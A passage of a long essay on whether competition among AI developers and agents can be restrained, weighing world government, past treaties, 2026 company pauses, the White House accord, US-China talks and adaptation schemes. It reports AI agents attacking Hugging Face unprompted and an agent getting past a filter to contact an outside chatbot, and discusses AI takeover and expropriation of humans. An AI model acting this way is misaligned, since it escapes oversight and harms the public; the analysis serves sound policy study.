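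Past totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan argues in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that such regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in them. Future leaders who are allowed to learn from freer countries may lose faith, but a regime that prevents this learning falls behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

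Caplan therefore regards any technology that solves the problem of succession as a great danger. Assadi lists some of the same technologies as ways for humanity to choose its future. Leaders who didn't age could stay in office indefinitely, and AIs with fixed goals could keep enforcing the same laws. The technologies that would help a good government hold back selection for a very long time would also help a bad one stay in power just as long.

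Bostrom accepts that a bad singleton would lack the usual corrections. Its people could not emigrate, no foreign power could intervene, and there would be no better-run country to copy. He suggests that a good singleton might guard against this by keeping many different societies within it. That would preserve some variety, but only as long as the central power tolerated it.

### Decay

An unrivalled government might also get worse without anyone seizing it. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, collects examples of systems that decay. As programmers add features to a large software system, its parts become more entangled and harder to change, until someone replaces the whole system. Laws similarly grow more complicated, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate less,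 and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a 2023 study of premodern states, which also found signs of decay with age.

Hanson presents this as an open question and asks whether a simple, modular world government might avoid decay. His examples suggest that competition helps by letting newer firms replace old ones. They don't show that it keeps any one institution healthy, since firms decline even in competitive markets. A world government would have no replacement waiting, so its decay could do more harm and last longer. But if it decayed enough to collapse, competition would start again, and the world government would only have postponed selection.

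Hanson has since warned that a competent world government could be dangerous too. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a world government run by futarchy, his own proposal, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. This government's goals are to preserve itself and please its residents. It might suppress rivals very effectively while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. A government couldn't suffer the worst of both decay and competent misrule, but its founders wouldn't know which to expect.

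### Comparing the risks

Caplan's 5 percent and the 12.5 percent from Assadi's formula are not directly comparable, because Caplan's figure is for a tyranny that begins within a thousand years, while Assadi's formula has no time limit and an evolutionary future need not be bad. Asking what a change in the odds would do is more useful than comparing the two figures.

Suppose the three factors are each 0.5, the bound is the true probability, and a campaign raises the chance of a world government from 50 to 60 percent. The probability of an evolutionary future then falls by 2.5 percentage points, from 12.5 to 10 percent. If a quarter of the additional world governments became lasting tyrannies, the risk of tyranny would rise by the same amount. For someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad, the campaign is therefore worthwhile only if that share is below a quarter.

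That threshold is the product of the other two factors, 0.5 × 0.5. If coordination or defence becomes more likely to succeed without a world government, the threshold falls and the case for a world government weakens. If both factors were 0.3, for example, the campaign would do more harm than good if more than 9 percent of the additional governments became tyrannies. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government, and this calculation gives one reason to try coordination first.

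## Whether past global agreements show that competition can be restrained

Assadi thinks multilateral coordination is one of the conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. No world government has ever existed, but rival states have made many agreements and kept some of them for decades. Fatalists sometimes say that rivals never coordinate when it matters, a claim that can be checked against five cases: the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear non-proliferation, the ban on biological weapons, restraint on human cloning, and the eradication of smallpox.

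### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, stable gases, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

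Any country with a chemical industry could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and sold CFCs to everyone else. To discourage this, members stopped trading in the gases with non-members. Richer members pay into a fund that covers poorer members' extra costs of complying. Members report their production and imports every year, and scientists independently measure the gases in the air.

According to the UN Environment Programme, members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out almost 99 percent of the substances it controls. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Substitutes were also cheaper than expected. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that halving CFC use would cost about $3.55 per kilogram, but by 1993 it estimated that eliminating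 CFCs would cost about $2.45 per kilogram.

Someone did violate the Montreal Protocol's ban on producing CFC-11. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan indicated that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years.

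The Montreal Protocol worked very well, but it was an easy test of whether competition can be restrained, because the United States, the largest user of CFCs, stood to gain even if no other country cut its use. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports the American government's estimates from the time. The treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, the benefits would still have been $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost. By contrast, in the kind of competition that Hanson and Bostrom describe, whoever holds back alone loses out to the others.

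### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because a country that gives them up while its enemy keeps them may lose a war. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. The gap doesn't measure what efforts at prevention achieved, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if they failed, and he may have been too gloomy even about that. But Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes and abandoned them, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs.

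Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects declared sites and keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991 gave them wider access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

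American power did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) describes how the United States tried to keep both allies and enemies from getting them, using tools that ranged from military protection to sanctions and threats. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. A treaty among equally powerful countries might have achieved less.

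The treaty also did little to stop the race between the countries that already had the bomb. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, 18 years after the treaty opened for signature, and has since fallen to about 12,000. An AI agreement that succeeded in the same way would keep most countries from building the most advanced systems, while the leaders kept competing. This would reduce the number of competitors but might not change which traits competition favors.

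### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs as weapons. Many of its members gave up little that their generals wanted, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

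The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas recount in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make civilian medicines, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, the first of whom, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect.

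The Biological Weapons Convention established a norm, since no government today claims a right to have biological weapons. But the convention has no inspections, so nobody can say how many governments obey the norm.

### Cloning and smallpox

The sheep Dolly, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many people expected human clones to follow soon. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and no international body inspects fertility clinics. Even so, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

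The absence of human clones is better evidence of weak demand for cloning than of strong restraint. Infertile couples have other options, and cloning is dangerous and so inefficient that Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. A similar norm against editing the genes of human embryos did not stop He Jiankui, who announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Most of his colleagues condemned the work, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

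Countries gave up even less to eradicate smallpox, because none gained an economic advantage from having the disease. But eradication required Cold War enemies to cooperate. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led its final phase at the World Health Organization (WHO). From 1967, health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after independent commissions had checked country by country. The campaign cost about $300 million. It was difficult to cheat by hiding an outbreak, because the rash is easy to recognise and the virus has no animal host where it could survive unnoticed.

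Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were producing large quantities of smallpox as a weapon. The Soviet government cooperated fully where it had nothing to lose, but cheated where it saw a military advantage and expected not to be caught.

### How AI compares

| Case | Substitute for what people gave up | Who could defect | Can others see it? | Military gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Other chemicals, at modest cost | Any country that makes chemicals | Yes, from air samples | None |
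| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some | Industrial states | Often, because bombs need rare materials | Very large |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | Any state with modern laboratories | Rarely | Doubtful, though Soviet leaders thought otherwise |
| Human cloning | Other fertility treatments | Any skilled clinic | Not until someone announces it | None |
| Smallpox | None needed | Any country that hid outbreaks | Yes, from the rash | None, except from keeping the virus |
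| Advanced AI | Existing models, while rivals hold back too | A few leading developers, and many smaller ones | Large data centres yes, the software inside them no | Probably very large |

Agreement was easier when substitutes were cheap, violations were visible and the military gain was small. The two clearest successes, against CFCs and smallpox, faced no serious obstacle on any of these points. Nuclear non-proliferation partly succeeded despite a very large military gain, because bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. An agreement on advanced AI would face two of these obstacles, since its military stakes are closer to those of nuclear weapons and its inspection problems are closer to those of biological weapons.

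In one respect AI is easier to restrain than biological weapons, because very few companies can currently build the most capable models. How much this helps depends on which models an agreement covers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports an objection from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, that large firms can absorb the fixed costs of regulation but the rules don't suit the "long tail of small custom models". Advocates of AI safety reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and customise. If they are right, an agreement among only the leading companies would be easier to reach than a broader one but would leave out some dangerous models.

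The number of producers may also rise if computing gets cheaper. No comparable trend threatened the ban on CFCs, because the industry switched to substitutes and had little reason to go back.

### Slowing a race and ending it

A fatalist can reply that these cases are famous because they succeeded. Other attempts failed. In 1899 several powers promised at The Hague not to use shells that spread poison gas, but both sides used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and an arms race followed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of the great powers' battle fleets, until Japan withdrew and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

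This is a good reason not to estimate the odds of success by counting famous treaties. But a single real success is enough to refute the claim that rivals never coordinate. Nor is a list of failures enough to justify fatalism about AI, which would be justified only if effort made no difference to the outcome. Even the naval treaty, which eventually failed, made a difference for more than a decade.

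A more serious problem for people who want to intervene is that none of these agreements is old. Suppose an agreement has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year. It has a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of less than 1 in 14,000. The Montreal Protocol's record of almost forty years is far too short to show that any agreement can be that stable.

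Smallpox is the one case in which people ended something for good, and they did it by reducing the virus's population to zero, apart from the samples that laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold. But most people who want to restrain selection among AI agents also want to keep using them. As long as there are many agents that differ from one another and pass on their differences, Lewontin's conditions for selection still hold, and selection can resume whenever the rules weaken.

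But an agreement may not have to last forever. Fifty years might be enough if it only had to hold until some technology made defence much easier than attack, or until people had learned to build agents whose values don't drift. Slowing a competition also gives people time to learn more about it. The developers who called for a slower pace in 2026 had this in mind, though over periods much shorter than 50 years.

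### The companies' pledges and pauses in 2026

Voluntary restraint suffered a setback in February 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the competitive pressure on safety that Dafoe describes.

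By July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together did not yet exist.

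The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model library Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted, however, that no formal agreement required anyone to slow down.

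OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training of its most capable models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI says that this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it acted without knowing what standards its rivals followed.

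These pauses are evidence against the strictest form of fatalism, because a leading company accepted a delay that its competitors did not share. But they followed accidents that could have hurt OpenAI itself. A firm may stop for a few weeks to repair a dangerous product and still be unwilling to fall permanently behind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for something more lasting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong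 models from the weak ones of the time. Now he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Banks already accept supervisors on similar terms. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step does not require a company to slow down, but it could solve part of the inspection problem because evaluators inside a company can see things that satellites cannot.

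Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. A company gives up nothing by endorsing a slower pace, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted within days that putting it into practice would be harder.

One obstacle to an agreement to compete less dangerously is competition law, which protects consumers by making companies compete. If rival firms agree to release new products more slowly, a court may treat them as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, in the Chinese edition of the Ukrainian news site UA.News. A government could remove this obstacle by requiring the slowdown.

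### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord instead. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

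The accord also left out the slower pace that several companies had endorsed earlier that month. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that the signatories already had most of these controls and that the accord is weaker than what any of them had publicly demanded. The author suspects that the signatories hope their existing practices will become law, which would burden smaller competitors more than them.

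They may well hope for that, but self-interest also helped the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support a phase-out and was well placed to sell the substitutes. An agreement that benefits the leading firms is more likely to last, as long as the rules also reduce the danger. The accord's weakness is that a company could comply with all four layers and still develop models as fast as it liked.

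The accord has since gained some deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the signatories met US officials in December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The government has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, or around the start of February. These dates at least let outsiders see whether the companies do what they said. The accord is slightly ahead of the Biological Weapons Convention in this respect, though companies still face no penalty for missing a deadline.

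### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) went further. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and resident evaluators, and that would let regulators block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

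A company that takes four months to build each model with the help of the previous one produces three generations a year. If it had to wait 90 days before each new model could start helping, the cycle would take about seven months, and it would produce 1.7 generations a year. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep helping during the wait. But a rival that ignored the rule would still gain an advantage with every generation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei wants a law for this reason, arguing that a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

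Anthropic is trying a weaker version on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable, which in the same example would allow about 2.7 generations a year. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects have continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

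Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since outsiders never saw the training run's original date and won't see it start. The author believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic described a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to continue. It also released new models on November 9, so customers had little reason to leave. Six weeks without a training run is a small sacrifice, and it provides little evidence of what Anthropic would do if waiting meant falling a year behind.

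Amodei hopes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which a successful company's safety practices attract staff and customers, and its rivals copy them. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the whole approach in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards safety, and he considers the standard of safety at the "top" badly inadequate. If he is right, the gain in safety does not justify the added speed. Amodei is trying to change the fitness function so that selection favours careful companies, which can work only where customers and staff can tell which companies are careful.

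On the same day, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI can surpass people and raising the limit as safeguards improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability by how accurately it predicts text. According to the Chinese edition of UA.News, Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate this figure in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but an agreement to limit intelligence would first need a unit that every company measured in the same way. OpenAI didn't say what should happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

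Ya Libnan reported that, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law on the subject and had no real enforcement. The companies had gone from asking for tools in July to delaying a model in November. That is quick by the standards of arms control, but models had kept improving in the meantime.

### Washington and Beijing

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and selection would then favour whichever country restrained its developers less. In September the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed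 to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

At a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and President Xi Jinping went a little further. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) gives Bessent's account, in which they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency gave a vaguer version, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to verify compliance. An officer could satisfy the wording by approving each of a machine's recommendations after two seconds, and no inspector could tell from outside how long the officer had thought about it.

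The commercial and military rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

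A channel for reporting accidents leaves the United States and China free to keep racing. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't restrain their arms race either. But in 1968 they jointly sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands. The United States and China may likewise find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous models away from everyone else than on limiting their own.

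## Adapting to selection

Agreements between rivals take years to negotiate and may not last. People who favour adapting ask what anyone can do in the meantime, or if the agreements never come. They advise owning some of the capital that will replace human labour, keeping humans and AIs under the same laws, and looking after those who would suffer during the change.

### Insuring against the loss of wages

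Most people own little besides their ability to earn a wage, so they would be in serious trouble if machines suddenly took most jobs. Hanson has long urged them to insure against this while investors still think it unlikely and cover is cheap. An ordinary insurer would go bankrupt if nearly all its customers claimed at once, but in Hanson's scheme the assets that would pay the claims exist from the start.

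A fund buys shares, bonds and property from around the world and splits each unit into two tickets. One ticket turns into a full unit if automation takes most jobs before a certain date, and the other turns into a full unit if it does not. Workers buy the automation tickets and investors buy the others. Suppose a unit costs $100 and an automation ticket sells for $5. The investor pays $95 for the other ticket and gets a full unit if most jobs have not been automated by the date. A worker who spends $300 gets 60 automation tickets, which would turn into units worth $6,000 at today's prices. As the date approaches, workers switch to tickets with later dates.

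Workers would normally pay for their own tickets, though Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy them for employees, and cities for residents. The trigger has to be something anyone can check. His example is a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years. But if participation fell as far over 25 years, the tickets might never pay. The rate also counts people looking for work, so it could stay high for some time after most workers had lost their jobs. Workers could sell their tickets early once the event looked likely, but the share of adults in work would be a better trigger.

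Hanson estimates that if the risk is 1 percent a year, insuring a $30,000 wage costs about $300 a year. That policy pays out $30,000, or one year's wages. To replace the wage permanently from investments that return 5 percent a year, a worker would need a $600,000 payout, and the premium would be $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage. The $300 policy would be enough only if capital earned about 100 percent a year after automation. Such returns fit Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month, but anyone who expects slower growth would need far more insurance.

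State unemployment insurance has a different weakness, because it relies on contributions from people in work. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* explains that these contributions shrink in a recession just as claims surge, and that automation could make these swings larger. Hanson's tickets avoid this problem, but people have to buy them beforehand, and those who need them most can least afford them. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no stocks in 2022.

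A government could buy tickets for everyone if it knew how much cover people wanted. In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, Parr (2022) argues that policy on technological unemployment should follow people's own attitudes to the risk, which avoids disputes about why work is valuable. Those attitudes may be hard to infer from what people do now. Hanson says he has yet to persuade any of his acquaintances who worry about AI to pursue the scheme, but they may not have thought about it much.

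Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insurance won't help if mass unemployment changes society for the worse. Hanson replied that the change will be less bad if more people have insurance. That is plausible for unrest caused by poverty, but insurance doesn't help if whoever holds power after automation refuses to honour the tickets.

### Law before values

Hanson's answer to that danger is to keep everyone under one system of law. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values*, he asked how people would choose a new country if they had to leave their own. They would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy cheap goods and be safe from robbery, and few would compare how the inhabitants answered surveys about their values. A retiree would care less about selling skills but just as much about robbery.

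Hanson thinks people should choose future AIs in the same way. As long as humans have skills to sell, they need capable partners who obey the law. Once AIs far surpass them, humans will be like retirees, who mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. In such a rich world, even a modest income should buy a comfortable life. What the AIs want matters little, provided they get it through trade. The plan depends on AIs using the same laws with each other as with humans, so that they can't easily discard the ones that protect humans.

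Some later writers propose giving AIs legal rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law humans and AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by trying to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would do both great harm. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can, so that both sides would have something to gain from peace.

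Their proposal assumes that AIs will want to hire people. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi drops this assumption and lets humans live entirely off what they own. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He would give AIs with stable goals a right to wages and property, though he doesn't think the models of early 2026 qualified. An AI that owned nothing would have little to lose by rebelling, while one with savings would want property to stay secure. Companies would also have a commercial reason to align their AIs, because an AI free to keep its wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to.

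Property rights would also give AIs a new way to multiply, because an AI with money could rent computers and run more copies of itself. AIs that spent their wages on copies would outnumber those that repaid their developers. The proposal might make robbery less likely but speed up selection, which is a serious drawback for anyone who agrees with Hendrycks that selection tends to favour selfish agents.

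### When states and markets no longer need people

Laws protect people only as long as someone enforces them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets have served people fairly well because they needed people's labour. If AI replaces that labour, states and markets lose this incentive to serve people, even if no AI plots against anyone.

About 60 percent of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Once AIs do the work more cheaply, competition pushes firms to replace their staff. As wages disappear, most people lose their power as consumers, and more and more production serves AIs or the few people who own them.

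States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police can refuse. Kulveit and his co-authors compare an automated state to countries that live off oil, whose governments depend less on taxing citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. An automated state could collect its taxes from AI companies and put down protests with machines that never refuse an order.

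Redistribution would replace people's lost income but could leave them with even less power. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an allowance, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. A country could keep people in important roles, but rivals that didn't would have an advantage, so selection would again act on countries.

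They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

Citizens of oil states don't always lose their influence. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs none of these things.

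The argument also requires automation to go very far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* is one of several accounts that assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An interruption would matter because, as Trammell explains, more machines make human labour more valuable as long as some important goods still need it, and labour's share of income could even rise. People would keep some bargaining power while that lasted.

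### Would AIs rob people who produce nothing?

Assadi answers that people don't have to be useful to keep their property. Property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take all of it and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would fear being next. In Russia, the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories after 1917, and industrial output fell by about 80 percent. There was also a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole fall.

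In AXRP's episode *48* (2026), the host Daniel Filan objects to his guest Assadi that Alaskans are useful to other Americans. He argues that AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, and that AIs that still worked would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi replies that an AI that is productive now will later become obsolete, so if it has savings, it will want a rule that protects idle owners.

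This reply is weaker if AIs never become idle. A program that replaced itself with a better version and passed on its property and goals would lose nothing from a rule against idle owners. Assadi asks why humans couldn't upgrade themselves too, perhaps as brain emulations. Filan answers that an AI is much easier to inspect and modify than a human brain.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a precedent for taking property from a limited group without frightening everyone else. The government made landlords sell most of the farmland they rented out, at prices that inflation soon made nearly worthless. The economy then grew rapidly for decades, so other owners evidently didn't conclude that they would be next. But the landlords lost only some of their property, and nobody killed them. Assadi's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason for AIs not to exterminate humans than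 as a reason to leave human wealth alone.

His own examples also show that expropriation can happen even when it isn't rational. Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged the Cherokee to take up modern farming, which would let them live on less land, and many did. Andrew Jackson's government later drove them out anyway. Assadi blames racism and a shortage of police to keep settlers away. He may be right that the expulsion harmed the United States by making other tribes distrust its offers, but the Cherokee still lost their land.

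Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if a single AI quickly surpassed the rest of civilisation, since that AI would have nobody to reassure. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without extra computing power, at 5 to 10 percent. The argument would also fail if AIs coordinated so well that they could rob humans without fearing one another, or if they arrived as a separate and far more powerful society, as the British did in Tasmania. His plan should work best if AI develops slowly, as Hanson expects, so that AIs join existing firms and courts gradually.

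### Living off a share of the capital

Even if nobody steals anything, human owners can lose ground by spending. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all capital and AIs with 10 percent. Everyone earns 10 percent a year. The AIs reinvest all of it, while humans consume 3 percent of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest. Human wealth then grows by 7 percent a year and AI wealth by 10 percent. After t years, the ratio of human to AI wealth is

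9 × (1.07/1.10)^t

The ratio reaches 1 after about 80 years, at which point humans own half of everything. The table shows how the result depends on what humans earn and consume.

| Humans earn | Humans consume | Human share falls to 50% | Human share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 240 years | 740 years |
| 10% | 3% | 80 years | 250 years |
| 9% | 3% | 60 years | 180 years |

The lower return in the last row is realistic for small investors. Trammell notes that they can't easily buy into private companies, which often grow fastest when young. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

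People can lose share without becoming poor. In the middle row, human wealth and consumption are more than 200 times higher after 80 years than at the start. How much people can buy depends on whether they need things whose supply is fixed, such as land. If all owners spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, humans' share of the land will match their share of the wealth. By the time they own 1 percent of all wealth, they can afford only a ninetieth of the land they had at the start. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute, unless people learn to feed and house themselves on much less land.

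The human share of wealth falls at a rate set by the gap between human and AI growth, however fast the whole economy grows. If the em era lasted only a year or two, as Hanson expects, humans who spent 3 percent a year would still own almost 90 percent of all wealth at its end. Saving is therefore a good plan for a short transition, but it doesn't secure the human share over centuries.

A tax like the one Bostrom proposed could hold the human share of wealth steady. If humans own half of all wealth and consume 3 percent of their holdings a year, the tax would have to be 1.5 percent of AI wealth a year. Trammell is concerned with inequality among people, and thinks a steep global tax on capital may be essentially the only way to contain it once work is fully automated. If only some countries imposed the tax, capital could move to the others, so the tax needs international agreement, which adaptation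 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Drifting values and shared goods

Bostrom's three doubts about free markets (theft, drifting values and underprovided public goods) apply to these plans too. He thought each side could rob the other, but the fitter agents would gain more than they lost because they were more productive. Savings and insurance don't help if the fitter agents get unfair laws passed, and shared law helps only if humans keep some influence over it.

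Drift would be a problem even with perfect property rights, because human owners also differ in how much they save. Suppose 1 percent of human wealth belongs to people who reinvest everything, while the rest belongs to people who consume 3 percent a year. After about 170 years, the reinvestors own half of all human wealth. Trammell likewise expects almost everything to end up with those who save most and invest for the highest long-run returns. Humans as a group might keep their share of the world, but it would belong to people who never spent it on their own enjoyment.

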